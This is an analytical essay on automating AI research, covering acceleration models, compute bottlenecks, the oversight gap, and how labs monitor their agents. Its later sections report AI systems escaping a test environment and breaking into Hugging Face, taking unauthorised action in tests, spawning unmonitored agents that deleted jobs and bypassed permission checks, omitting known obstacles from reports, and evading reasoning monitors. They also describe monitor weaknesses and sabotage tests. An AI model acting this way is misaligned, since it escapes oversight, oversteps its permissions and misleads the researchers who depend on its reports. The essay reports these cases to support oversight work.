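A common way to describe research is Ȧ = F^λ × A^(1 − β), where *F* is the total research effort of people and AI. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The direct effect is then 1 − β, and the effect through better models is λ × ε(F, C) × ε(C, A). Putting these into the condition and dividing by β gives

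(λ/β) × ε(F, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The three factors are the return to research and development, how strongly research effort responds to capability, and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Because the factors are multiplied together, a low value for one can offset high values for the others. A model that does the work of a thousand researchers would not start a self-sustaining acceleration if almost no better algorithms were left to find.

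### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in ECI points to estimate whether the condition holds today. They calculate that progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. By their rough estimate, each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched.

If each point raises research productivity by 15%, five points double it. The threshold therefore means, roughly, that doubling research effort produces five more points. If those five points double productivity again, the process can repeat without weakening. If each point raises productivity by only 9%, five points raise it by 54%, so the next round is weaker.

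The 9% is based on how much engineers say AI speeds them up. If they overestimate this, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising lately, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even the latest Slack polls don't clearly show that Anthropic is above the threshold. Their average doubled from about 6 to 12 in a few months. According to dprkay, the recent trend in METR's graph is 29 points a year. If the polls were three months apart, Anthropic's models would have gained about seven points in that time, so the poll average would have risen about 10% per point. This is only a rough check, because it treats points on Anthropic's index as equal to ECI points and assumes the poll answers are accurate.

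### Twice as fast without running away

Progress can be much faster even if it falls short of the threshold. Suppose growth in staff and chips would raise capability by 10 points a year without help from AI, and each point gained improves research enough to produce another half a point. The first 10 points lead to 5 more, those lead to 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. AI has doubled the pace of progress, but the total stays finite because each round adds half as much as the one before.

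If each point produces *s* extra points, the total is 1/(1 − *s*) times what it would be without the feedback.

| Extra points from each point (*s*) | Long-run pace relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady pace |

The estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15% corresponds to an *s* of about 0.6, so Cunningham and colleagues' calibration is compatible with progress about twice as fast. However, METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't confirm this calibration, because the table gives the pace after the feedback has had time to take full effect, and METR compared the past year with a period when AI already gave some help.

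If staff and chips stopped growing, the 10 points that start each year's series would disappear. Models would still help researchers, but progress would gradually slow down unless *s* were above 1, in which case it would keep speeding up. Even below 1, small changes in *s* matter a great deal. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.8 doubles the pace from 2.5 to 5 times the initial 10 points, although progress still isn't self-sustaining.

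The model can also include money. Better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys chips, and more chips help produce better AI. This wider loop could be strong enough even if the research loop alone is not, but it works more slowly because chips take years to order, build and install.

### If research runs short of chips

Everything so far assumes that more capable models can keep adding to research. They may not be able to if there aren't enough chips to test their ideas. The answer depends on how well research labour, from people or AI, can replace experiment compute. A standard formula for this is

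R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here *R* is research output, *L* is labour and *K* is experiment compute, with labour and compute counting equally at the start. σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, the same measure that Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. If σ is above 1, more labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. If it is near 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions.

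*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline version compares how much compute the companies used per researcher with the relative cost of compute and researchers. The companies used much more compute per researcher as compute became cheaper, which gave a σ of 2.58. This suggests that laboratories can readily substitute compute and researchers for each other.

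The other version counts experiments at close to the size of the best current models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment needs far more compute than it used to. Measured this way, σ is −0.10, which is effectively zero because a negative value makes no sense in this formula.

The table shows what each answer would mean if AI greatly increased research labour while the number of chips stayed the same.

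| Increase in labour | Research output if σ = 2.58 | Research output if σ is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.6 times | No increase |
| 100 times | 35 times | No increase |

The same history therefore supports both a large acceleration and none. Which is right depends mostly on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Karpathy's agent found improvements that carried over to a model with twice as many layers, but Anthropic's best-known result on weak supervisors almost disappeared when researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. The data come from four companies and mostly predate coding agents, so they don't show which case is more typical.

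Agents might also make better use of scarce chips by writing faster code, stopping bad runs early and choosing better experiments. If better algorithms reduce the compute a useful test needs, the same chips can run more tests. None of this helps much if the only informative test is a full-sized training run.

METR found no evidence that a bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic progress would prevent further gains at Anthropic over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

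Cunningham and colleagues describe other factors that could limit how much automation speeds up research. If agents lack research taste, the need for human judgment could slow the work. A laboratory might not have enough inference compute to run all the agents it could use. Good data might also run short, although some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. In the longer term, a lack of power or capital could slow growth in the supply of chips, and algorithmic progress has so far depended on that growth.

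### Why a speedup may be temporary

AI agents already speed up code and tune training settings well, but they have had trouble inventing new training methods. If a laboratory needs both kinds of work, rapid progress in one can speed up its research overall for only a limited time.

Suppose overall efficiency depends equally on two sets of algorithms, and neither can fully make up for weaknesses in the other (σ = 0.5 in the formula above). At first, people improve both by 10% a quarter. Then agents take over the first set and double its efficiency every quarter, while people keep improving the second by 10%.

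| Quarter after agents take over | First set | Second set | Overall efficiency | Overall growth in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.21 | 1.86 | 31% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.46 | 2.68 | 18% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.14 | 4.25 | 11% |

At first, overall progress is four times as fast as before. Two years later it is almost back to the old rate, although the agents are still doubling the efficiency of their half every three months. The laboratory keeps its gains, and its algorithms are nearly twice as efficient as they would have been without agents. But for progress to become much faster again, agents would have to start improving the other half too.

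Someone who saw only the first two quarters could easily mistake this spurt for the start of a permanent acceleration. The feedback condition can mislead in the same way, because the elasticities can change. A feedback loop that is strong enough today may weaken once agents have made the improvements they are good at finding, or strengthen when a new model can help with work that used to need people.

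A lasting acceleration could also be limited to what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. AI might keep improving at the optimisation tasks that make its own algorithms better, but improve more slowly at medicine, law or running a company. Research inside the laboratories would then speed up and benchmark scores for checkable tasks would rise, but most people outside the laboratories would see much less change.

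## What is lost when people are taken out, and what keeps them in?

When a researcher runs an experiment herself, she can catch mistakes and stop before an expensive step. She also learns why the result came out as it did, and her colleagues can hold her to account afterwards. An agent replaces her labour, but the laboratory has to find another way to get these benefits.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary of Anthropic's own report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent launched further agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. No monitor covered these further agents, so people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. The further agents also bypassed the usual permission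 checks, and the company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this.

### Why a weaker reviewer can still help

Even if models already review code better than people do, a human reviewer can still be useful, because her value depends on which faults she misses as well as how many. Suppose a model misses 10% of serious faults. Adding a second copy that misses the same ones doesn't help. Adding a person who misses 30% reduces the share that gets past both reviewers to 3%, provided her misses are unrelated to the model's.

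In practice the benefit is smaller, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. The reviewer also has to read the code, and the silent approvals at the company in He and colleagues' study suggest that many reviewers barely do.

The understanding that people gain by doing the work is harder to replace. If the next model turns out to be weak at geometry, the researcher who wrote the duplicate filter may remember that it threw out many pages with diagrams. If an agent wrote the filter, somebody has to know what to look for in the agent's logs.

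Programmers have given up this kind of knowledge before. Few of them read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, which lets them write far more complex software. They can skip this because compilers rarely make mistakes, but coding agents are far less reliable.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper separates both from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and tools available, because a company may have the capacity and not use it.

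As a rough illustration, a team's work might need 100 hours of careful review a week and get 80, leaving a gap of 20 hours. If agents triple the team's output, the work needs 300 hours of review. Automated checks that reliably do 200 of those hours would bring the gap back to 20, as long as people still do their 80. If the checks seem so good that people cut their own reviewing to 30 hours, the gap grows to 70, even though the team has more review capacity than it started with.

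Automation can therefore widen or narrow the gap. Agents free researchers from routine work and leave logs far more detailed than any person's notes. A laboratory can also monitor an agent continuously, which few employees would accept. But agents produce more work to check, their results may be harder to follow, and researchers who no longer build things themselves gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision about the next model also matters more. Chan and colleagues add that a laboratory with very few researchers would leave dangerous decisions to a handful of people, with little to restrain them.

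They propose 14 metrics for following all this. The table gives the six that bear most directly on oversight.

| Metric | What it would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-generated work, by amount of review | Whether review catches what it should | Someone has to trace each defect back to its origin |
| Tests with agents told to sabotage research | How often the company's safeguards catch them | Agents may behave differently without such orders |
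| Researchers' use of time | Hours people spend on oversight | Staff may object to being tracked |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the big choices | Relies on what staff report |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | The company has to detect them |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | Where a person can still say no | Lists go out of date |

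The metrics are more useful together. If AI plays a growing part in large decisions while defects in its work are rising, the laboratory has a problem that it could not detect from either figure alone. Chan and colleagues want companies to start with the permission lists, the survey on decisions and the record of researchers' time, which they consider the easiest to collect. Tracing defects takes the most work, but it is the only one of the 14 metrics that they describe as tracking the gap directly.

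### A billion decisions in a month

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds, Mint reports. Figures published by Anthropic show that the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. People couldn't do this by hand, because even at ten seconds a decision, a billion would occupy about 16,000 people full-time for the month.

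An offline monitor checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards, partly to find problems that build up slowly across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a second automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could read the 50 in about a working day, while reading all the flagged ones would take more than 400 people working full time each week.

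So oversight of these agents is almost entirely automated, though the online monitor can at least stop an action before it happens. But the number of blocked decisions is weak evidence of how well the monitor works. It may have stopped 21,000 of 22,000 harmful actions, or 21,000 of 200,000, or it may have blocked mostly harmless ones.

Reading a random sample of what the monitor allowed would help only a little, because serious cases are rare. If people read 3,000 transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful. With 50 million transcripts a week, up to 50,000 of them could still be harmful.

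A more informative test is to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, as Chan and colleagues did in their sabotage tests. Anthropic has let an outsider try something similar. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The August risk report also acknowledged that offline monitoring didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

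Automated safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of Anthropic's safety filters did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The fault also switched off the log of what the filter would have caught. Colleagues would have noticed a human reviewer's absence sooner. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse.

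People enter OpenAI's monitoring at the end of an automated chain. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff in safety, security and research. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible for people who have little time to understand an alert, because it favors pausing when they are unsure.

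The system adds about 20% to the inference compute of the agents it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, a laboratory that monitored all of its agents this way could run about 17% fewer of them.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised action against real targets in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had removed the models' usual safeguards and given them internet access.

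BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, since OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind. A better test came in September, when a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

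The July incident delayed OpenAI's development work considerably. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work around the new rules. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many jobs that used its newest model, Astra, had not restarted. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total.

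Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. At the median pay used earlier, this part of the company's costs comes to about $50 million a year, although the features the engineers would otherwise have built may be worth more.

A two-week pause takes up about 4% of a year. A laboratory that has doubled its pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has, could pause for six months a year and still improve its models as fast as it used to. It would fall behind only rivals that did not pause, which is why competition makes even short pauses hard to accept.

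Some of the delay is now permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and that each model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", with serious preventive controls in the meantime.

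### Restricting one model

OpenAI's restrictions of 7 August applied only to Astra-class models, and their effect was very different from that of the July shutdown. Compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and about 85% of the freed chips went to other models, whose allocation OpenAI reports rose by 17.2%.

These three figures are enough to estimate the sizes of the two groups. The table sets Astra's allocation before the restrictions at 100.

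| Models | Before 7 August | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 |
| All others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra-class models fell from about a quarter of the total to a little over a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions mostly moved OpenAI's chips to other work.

This may have been all the company wanted, since the danger came from one class of models. But a regulator who hoped to slow AI development in general would achieve little by restricting only the most capable models. The rule would also have to limit total compute or determine where the freed chips could go. OpenAI similarly argues that debates about the pace of progress should cover how laboratories use compute that comes under new controls.

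Human approval could have the same problem. If a laboratory requires it for one class of models, teams in a hurry have a reason to use a different class.

The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. They measure allocation, not what researchers learned, which may have been much less than the original experiments would have shown. The restrictions may also have delayed safety work, because tests of new safety and security measures had used most of the chips devoted to Astra-class experiments in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

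### Safety thresholds

The strongest reason to keep people involved is still that agents often fail without them. OpenAI reports that its agents finish only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. But this reason weakens as models improve, so it matters whether anything else would keep people involved.

Laboratories have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain levels of capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model rated High in a risk category, and also during development for one rated Critical. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

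In the 2025 framework's AI self-improvement category, a model reaches High if it helps every OpenAI researcher, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical, roughly, if it can fully automate AI research. The poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest model to a mid-career engineer used almost the same comparison as the High threshold.

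In June 2026, OpenAI rated none of its GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement. On 17 November it gave that rating to GPT-6.2 Astra, the first High-rated model it has released. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

The main condition of a High rating applies to release, but the risks of automated research arise mostly inside the company, where staff often use a model before the public can. GPT-6.2 Astra needs safeguards during development only because OpenAI also rates it Critical for cybersecurity, so a model with the same research ability but weaker hacking skills would not have needed them.

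The rating rests partly on five tests, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists from OpenAI's system card. In them, a model must find the cause of failed experiments, write faster code for chips, speed up the training of a small model, improve a trained model, and compete on machine-learning problems. A program can easily grade most of this work, so the tests show little about whether a model has the judgement to run research unsupervised. In thezvi's view, they give a good enough picture only when combined with experience of using the model.

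The system card also describes how automated research could go wrong unnoticed. A model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Such work could look ordinary, get past automated checks and human review, and weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. A researcher who reads only the report would miss those obstacles. OpenAI has also found that Astra-class models, when told to try, can evade monitors that read their reasoning, and it concludes that it needs other ways to audit these models.

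The thresholds described here do not require a person at any particular step of research. A laboratory could meet them with automated monitors and keep people only for the final decisions.

### Customers, liability and the law

Customers may push laboratories to be careful, but they see the product and not how the company made it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* raises the question of whether OpenAI can offer businesses credible safeguards while it reorganises, but a journalist's question doesn't show that buyers choose a model because of such safeguards. Buyers are more likely to react to a visible failure than to an unreviewed change in a training run.

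A company whose agents damage someone else's systems may also have to pay for the damage. It might still be liable if it had replaced its human reviewer with an automated monitor, and the change could make it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. Fear of liability is a real reason for caution, but its strength is hard to estimate because courts have had little chance to settle such questions.

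Most of the EU's legal duties for AI developers begin when a model goes on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models, includes assessing the risks of the most capable models during development. But a model that a laboratory used only for its own research could largely fall outside these rules.

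California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers more of what laboratories do internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. They have to report on an individual model only when they release it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but does not take effect until January 2027.

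OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework showing how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the EU and OpenAI OpCo responsible in California. Under the EU rules, OpenAI also commits to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, though at the pace of 2026 a laboratory can release several models in that time.

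These laws make a company answerable for describing and managing risk, but they don't require a person to approve what an agent does to a training run. Toner and colleagues also found in January that the early transparency laws did not focus on signs of automated research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect some of these figures, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions and its attempts to subvert research, and perhaps publish only industry totals.

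### Could automated safety research make up for it?

Laboratories reply that agents can also speed up safety research, and this is already partly true. No team of people could check a billion decisions a month, and agents have beaten human researchers on several safety problems where results could be scored.

Anthropic also seems to automate safety research at least as readily as other research. In the July sample described earlier, safety research used 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, twice its share of compute for R&D overall. Anthropic considers both figures conservative, and Business Today notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

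Safety research may also be harder to speed up, because its results are harder to measure. Researchers can time a program to check that it runs faster, but a model that seems to have stopped misbehaving may only have become better at hiding it. Even if safety and capabilities research both became twice as fast, people outside the laboratories would still work at their old pace. In the two years a government might need to write a rule, models would advance as much as they used to in four.

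Automated safety work can replace a human check only if people can test the result without trusting the agent that produced it. Researchers can test a new monitor, for example, by planting a hundred acts of sabotage and counting how many it catches. They can then use it even if nobody fully understands how an agent designed it, and the laboratory is better off if it catches more than human reviewers did.

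No such test exists for an agent's argument that a new model will behave well in situations nobody has tried. Somebody has to judge the reasoning, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to be convincing and wrong in this kind of work. If another model judges the argument, the two may share a blind spot. A laboratory that removed its safety researchers because of such an argument would lose the people best able to find mistakes in it.

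OpenAI writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. It says people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. To decide well, they need enough time and knowledge to disagree with what the agents report.
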